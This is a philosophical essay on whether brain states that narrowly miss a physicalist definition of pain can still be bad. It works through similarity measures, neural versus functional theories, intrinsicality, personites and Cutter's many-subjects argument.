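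If no measure of similarity is better than any other, a physicalist who thinks Q is harmless can defend her view by choosing a measure on which the twentieth receiving system counts for a thousand units and each of the others for one. P and Q are then a thousand units apart, so Q can be harmless without violating the small-differences principle. But this defence is too easy, because someone who thought that only right-handed people's toothaches mattered could protect his view in the same way, by giving handedness an enormous weight.

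David Lewis answered Goodman in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) by arguing that some properties are more natural than others. Having a certain mass or charge is a perfectly natural property, and things that share such a property really resemble each other. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. Belonging to the set that contains only my toothache and a certain pebble is a very unnatural property, so sharing it hardly counts as a resemblance. A measure that inflates the twentieth system is also bad, unless that system really does something the others do not.

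Naturalness is a poor guide to value on its own, though. Mass is as natural as a property can be, but a toothache is no worse in a 1,400-gram brain than in a 1,300-gram one. If reductive physicalism is true, naturalness also doesn't favour the boundary of consciousness over nearby ones. According to Geoffrey Lee, only anti-reductionists hold that some experiential properties are perfectly natural. The reductionist has two long definitions that differ in one number, and "reaches at least fifteen systems" is no more natural than "reaches at least fourteen".

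Naturalness can rule out rigged measures of similarity, but something else has to determine which similarities matter. The best candidate is the physicalist's definition of a toothache. If a toothache is bad because of what it is, then features outside that definition, such as the weight of the brain, should not affect how bad it is.

She might still insist that all that matters is whether a state falls on the right side of the cut-off in that definition. Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, describe a man with a similar preference. He wants to be thin but cares about no other difference in body shape, so he would as soon be enormous as just miss being thin. They think it is a similar mistake to rank possible worlds by how things go for persons while ignoring properties that differ from personhood only in where their boundaries lie. They are discussing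 personhood, but it is hard to see why a reductive physicalist should treat consciousness differently, since on her view a state hurts just by passing the cut-off.

### Three systems, two rankings

If the definition of a toothache determines which similarities count, then the neural and functional identity theories give different measures of similarity. The toothache is still at (60, 20) on the invented map. In this example, which also uses invented thresholds, the neural theory counts a state as a toothache only if the nerve cells fire at least 58 times per second, and the functional theory does so only if the signal reaches all twenty systems.

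Three systems can be compared with the toothache. The first is an anaesthetised brain whose sensory areas still work fairly well, so the cells fire 56 times per second, but only two systems receive the signal. The second is the brain of a man with a bad molar who is running from a fire and doesn't notice his tooth. His cells fire 40 times per second, and nine systems receive the signal. The third is a silicon system with no nerve cells, which broadcasts a damage signal to nineteen of its twenty subsystems.

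| System | Difference in firing rate | Neural rank | Receiving systems missing | Functional rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised brain | 4 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Running man's brain | 20 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Silicon system | no nerve cells to compare | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The order reverses completely. If value can change by at most 10 per unit on either measure, the neural theory gives the anaesthetised brain a value of −60 or worse and implies nothing about the value of the other two systems. The functional theory gives the silicon system a value of −90 or worse and implies nothing about the value of the two brains. A physicalist who accepts the moral contagion argument should therefore worry about anaesthetised patients if they hold the neural theory, and about machines if they hold the functional theory.

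If somebody is unsure which theory is true, it is better to keep the two distances separate and average the values that the theories give. If she thinks the theories equally likely, and assumes that none of these states is good, she should expect a badness of at least 30 from the anaesthetised brain and at least 45 from the silicon system. Adding the distances together gives misleading results. If one missing system counts for *w* spikes per second, the anaesthetised brain is 4 + 18*w* units from the toothache and the running man's brain is 20 + 11*w* units from it. The running man's brain is then closer whenever *w* is greater than about 2.3, although it is not close to a toothache on either theory.

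This assumes that one of the theories is right. If Birch is correct that nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to the neural mechanism or to the functional property, there may be no correct ranking of the three systems. On each theory, some non-conscious states would still closely resemble conscious ones, such as a pattern that fires slightly too slowly or a broadcast that misses one system.

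Functional theorists also have to choose how to measure similarity. One simple account defines pain as the state that makes people wince, worry and want it to stop. On that account, the running man may score higher than the table suggests, because he may protect the sore side of his jaw without noticing. A silicon system with no face cannot wince. Counting typical effects instead of receiving systems could therefore rank him first.

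### Whether a functional state is intrinsic

The moral contagion argument compares the intrinsic nature of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* contrasts mass, which is intrinsic, with weight, which is not. A broadcast is intrinsic to the brain that contains the signal and its receivers, but for the signal itself, being broadcast is more like weight because it depends on the receivers.

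Suppose a laboratory grows a cluster of nerve cells in a dish and makes it fire exactly as the cells carrying the patient's damage signal do. The two bursts of firing are alike in themselves, but only the patient's makes her attend to her jaw, remember the dentist's number and complain. On the functional theory, the patient's burst is a toothache because of its role, so the burst in the dish is not one.

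The signal's dispositions also depend on its surroundings. The burst in the patient would make her groan if somebody tapped the tooth, but only because her speech systems are connected. Similarly, a password gives you access to your account only while the bank recognises it.

If we apply the small-differences principle to bursts of firing, it implies that the burst in the dish is exactly as bad as the toothache, because the two have no intrinsic differences. A functional theorist should reject this. She can argue that we compared the wrong things, without claiming that small differences ever matter a great deal.

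The remedy is to compare whole systems. Under the revised principle, if two systems differ only slightly in intrinsic nature, then what happens in them differs only slightly in value. The dish contains the signal without its receivers, so it is very different from the patient's brain, which contains both. A brain in P and a brain in Q still differ by only one receiver, so the argument about them still works.

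But comparing whole systems brings back the problem of measurement. Suppose that a brain has a thousand groups of cells and that a toothache involves twenty of them. If a dentist cures the toothache, the other 980 groups may stay the same. By a simple count, the brain before treatment and the brain after it are 98 per cent alike, yet all the badness has gone. A principle that used this measure would either be false or allow such steep changes in value that it implied nothing about Q. We have to give the twenty groups extra weight, and justifying that again requires an account of what a toothache is.

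Fred Dretske and Michael Tye have held that what you experience depends partly on what has caused states like yours in the past, so two brains could match in every internal detail and still differ in experience. Cutter allows for such theories by comparing only things that also share the relevant history. His limit on differences in value likewise applies to lives or states that are almost exactly alike in all fundamental descriptive respects, extrinsic as well as intrinsic.

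The moral contagion argument can use this version. P and Q can be states of the same patient, with the same past and the same rotten molar, so they are alike outside the brain as well as inside it. The principle then does not depend on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. It also allows a woman to treasure her mother's ring more than an exact copy, because the two rings have different histories. It supports weaker conclusions about the silicon system, whose history and surroundings may be nothing like the patient's, but the argument does not need that system.

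This version also avoids a difficulty raised by Lewtas (2014) in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*. Lewtas argues that physics describes things only by what they do. In physics, an electron is a bundle of tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, and larger objects are structures of such bundles. Physicalists take their picture of the world from science, so they must think the physical world consists entirely of extrinsic properties. But experience seems to have a quality of its own, apart from anything it does. Lewtas argues that this quality does not reduce to extrinsic properties, and concludes that physicalism is false.

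If physical states had no intrinsic nature, the toothache and the state of a pebble could not differ in intrinsic nature. The original small-differences principle would then imply, absurdly, that the pebble's state is exactly as bad as the toothache.

The physicalist should object to Lewtas's definition. Lewtas defines a thing's intrinsic properties as whatever remains after we set aside its structure in space and time, its dispositions and its relations to things outside it. This excludes shape, a standard example of an intrinsic property. Lewtas quotes David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's remark that the redness we perceive in a sunset is "as intrinsic as squareness". Squareness is a shape, so they must mean something broader by "intrinsic" than he does.

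Marshall (2014) argues in *The Varieties of Intrinsicality* that philosophers have several notions of intrinsicality, which serve different purposes. Lewtas's notion may be useful for asking whether physics leaves something out. The moral contagion argument needs only the ordinary notion, on which the arrangement of a brain's parts and their effects on one another can be intrinsic to the brain.

### Shorter-lived things in the dentist's chair

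Most of P's neighbours are states that a brain *might* be in, but some philosophers think that near-duplicates of people already exist, and that a great many of them are in the same place as you.

The idea builds on Lewis's view of how things persist. Suppose a tooth is sound in March and rotten in June. If the same tooth is both, then being rotten looks like a relation between the tooth and a time, which would make it extrinsic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis concluded that things persist by having different parts at different times, so the tooth has a sound March part and a rotten June part. Similarly, a person is a long series of stages. But if the whole series makes up a thing, shorter runs of stages seem to make up things too. Mark Johnston calls these shorter-lived things personites.

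A life of eighty years lasts about 29,200 days. If we count only runs of consecutive whole days, it contains more than 426 million, including the complete life. Of these runs, 14,600 end on the night the person turns forty.

Dorr and Hawthorne reconstruct Johnston's main argument roughly as follows.

1. Necessarily, every person has moral status.
2. If something lacks moral status, its intrinsic nature rules out its having moral status.
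3. Many personites have an intrinsic nature that a person could have.
4. Therefore, many personites have moral status.

A personite that ends tonight seems intrinsically just like a possible person who dies tonight. That person would have moral status, so the personite's nature does not rule out moral status. By the second premise, the personite therefore has it too.

Johnston thinks the consequences are absurd. If you have a root canal today for the sake of a painless year, the personites that end tonight suffer the drilling but don't benefit from it. It would apparently be wrong to take on any gruelling short-term task, because some personites would suffer without compensation. Johnston therefore rejects the broadly naturalistic theories that imply there are personites. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford defends the less drastic view that commonsense ethics remains workable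 even if personites have the same moral status as persons.

Dorr and Hawthorne accept that each of us overlaps countless similar objects, but they reject the third premise. In one of their examples, an object shares all the stages of a man called Mark until he first visits Budapest, and could not possibly exist after that. If Mark were vaporised on arrival, he and the object would share every stage. Dorr and Hawthorne say that only Mark would still be a person, because he could have seen Budapest and the object could not.

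They also argue that this is an intrinsic difference. Being *that very thing* surely depends on nothing outside the thing, so no personite shares its complete intrinsic nature with a person. Johnston could reply that duplicates need to share only qualitative properties, which do not depend on the identity of any particular individual. *Intrinsic Properties and Relations* defines duplicates in this way. Dorr and Hawthorne answer that personhood is itself qualitative and intrinsic:

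1. Nobody can turn a person into a non-person without changing something within the person's boundaries.
2. So every person has some intrinsic property that guarantees being a person.
3. A property that always comes with such a guarantee is itself intrinsic.
4. So being a person is intrinsic, and so is *not* being a person.

A personite therefore has an intrinsic, qualitative property that no person could have, namely not being a person. Many philosophers would find the fourth step surprising. Williams (2011) observes in *Part-Intrinsicality* that being a person at a time seems intrinsic, but that standard notions of intrinsicality cannot capture this, because a large part of a person is apparently not a second person only because it belongs to something bigger.

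This answer may or may not solve the problem of personites, but it doesn't help with Q. A patient might be in P on Monday and in Q on Tuesday. She is the same person on both days, so facts about which thing she is, or what she could have survived, cannot explain why P was terrible and Q was harmless.

Johnston also suggests a similarity principle closer to the moral contagion argument. He holds that if two beings are significantly alike in their intrinsic nature, one cannot have moral status while the other has none. He thinks we need this principle to explain why we recognise the moral status of other races and species. Unlike the small-differences principle, it is all or nothing, so applying it repeatedly along a chain of similar things leads to the conclusion that pebbles have moral status.

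Dorr and Hawthorne's reply to arguments from similarity does threaten both principles. A twenty-dollar banknote overlaps innumerable objects that are almost exactly like it but are not banknotes. It would be silly to infer that each of them is worth at least nineteen dollars. A thing has to be of the right kind to have any monetary value, and these objects are not. Dorr and Hawthorne think the scale of pain works the same way. On their view, objects that overlap a person in severe pain are not in slightly milder pain, because they have no mental states.

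A physicalist could say that Q is likewise not on the scale. But a banknote's value, unlike the badness of a toothache, depends on what people will accept for it. Also, when we give no value to the objects that overlap the banknote, we have already counted the twenty dollars, whereas when a patient is in Q, we have not already counted anybody's pain. If we leave Q out, we treat the groaning woman in the chair as if nothing were wrong with her.

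### How many patients there are

Cutter's many-subjects argument starts from the commonsense belief that there is exactly one conscious being in your chair. Cutter argues that if physicalism were true, there would be many, so physicalism is false.

In one version the extra subject is your brain. Brainy is an imagined brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates so that it matches yours exactly. On a physicalist view Brainy is presumably conscious, since nothing else in the vat is a better candidate. If intrinsic duplicates never differ in whether they are conscious, your brain is conscious too. You are also conscious, and you are not your brain, because your brain weighs only about three pounds and will probably outlast you.

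Another version starts with atoms that are neither clearly part of you nor clearly not, such as those in loose hairs, dying skin cells and half-digested food. With twenty such atoms, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to choose which to include, and each seems to give a human-shaped object. Cutter calls these objects person-candidates, and argues that if one of them is conscious, many are.

Larger people tend to have far more candidates than smaller people. Suppose a dentist has one dose of painkiller and two patients with equally bad toothaches. If each candidate feels the pain, and she should relieve as many sufferers as she can, she ought to treat the larger patient. Cutter, who takes this point from Jonathan Simon, thinks such results give us a moral reason to believe there is only one sufferer per patient.

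The candidates all exist at once, so the argument does not move step by step from one to the next. Peter Unger, who raised the general puzzle about overlapping objects, warns in *The Mental Problems of the Many* against mistaking such reasoning for a sorites.

One of Cutter's reasons for thinking that many candidates are conscious relies on a version of the small-differences principle. Suppose that candidate C1 is in agony and that candidate C2 differs from C1 only in lacking one atom. If C2 were not conscious, it would not be badly off, and one atom would make an enormous difference in value, which the principle rules out. So C2 is conscious. The moral contagion argument combines the same principle with the assumption that Q is *not* conscious, and concludes that Q is bad anyway.

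Cutter acknowledges that someone like Geoffrey Lee could likewise say that C2 is not conscious but is as badly off as if it were in pain. He objects that the dentist would still have about a million victims to consider when treating a single patient. This is a good objection to using Lee's view to solve the problem of too many subjects, but it doesn't count against the claim that Q is bad, because a patient in Q need not overlap anybody else.

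Physicalists can also escape Cutter's argument by denying that the extra objects exist. Perhaps atoms make up something only when their activity constitutes a life, so that there are people but no brains or collections of doubtful atoms. Cutter concedes that this view can probably avoid all versions of his argument, although he finds it arbitrary and hard to believe. But denying the extra objects does not rule out Q, which is a state an ordinary patient could be in rather than an extra object in her chair.

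If objects that differ from you only in what could happen to them had moral status too, every person would come with infinitely many of them. Saving a hundred people and saving three would then both save infinitely many things with moral status. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that, instead of counting these objects, we might measure the volume they occupy in a space of similar things, in such a way that the total is roughly proportional to the number of ordinary people, so that we could still compare outcomes by counting people.

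No such adjustment would deal with Q. Personites and person-candidates share the stages or nearly all the matter of a person with a toothache, so a dentist who cures that person also removes whatever pain they have. But Q can occur without anyone having a toothache. If Q is nearly as bad as a toothache, a dentist who treats only patients who feel pain will leave it untreated.
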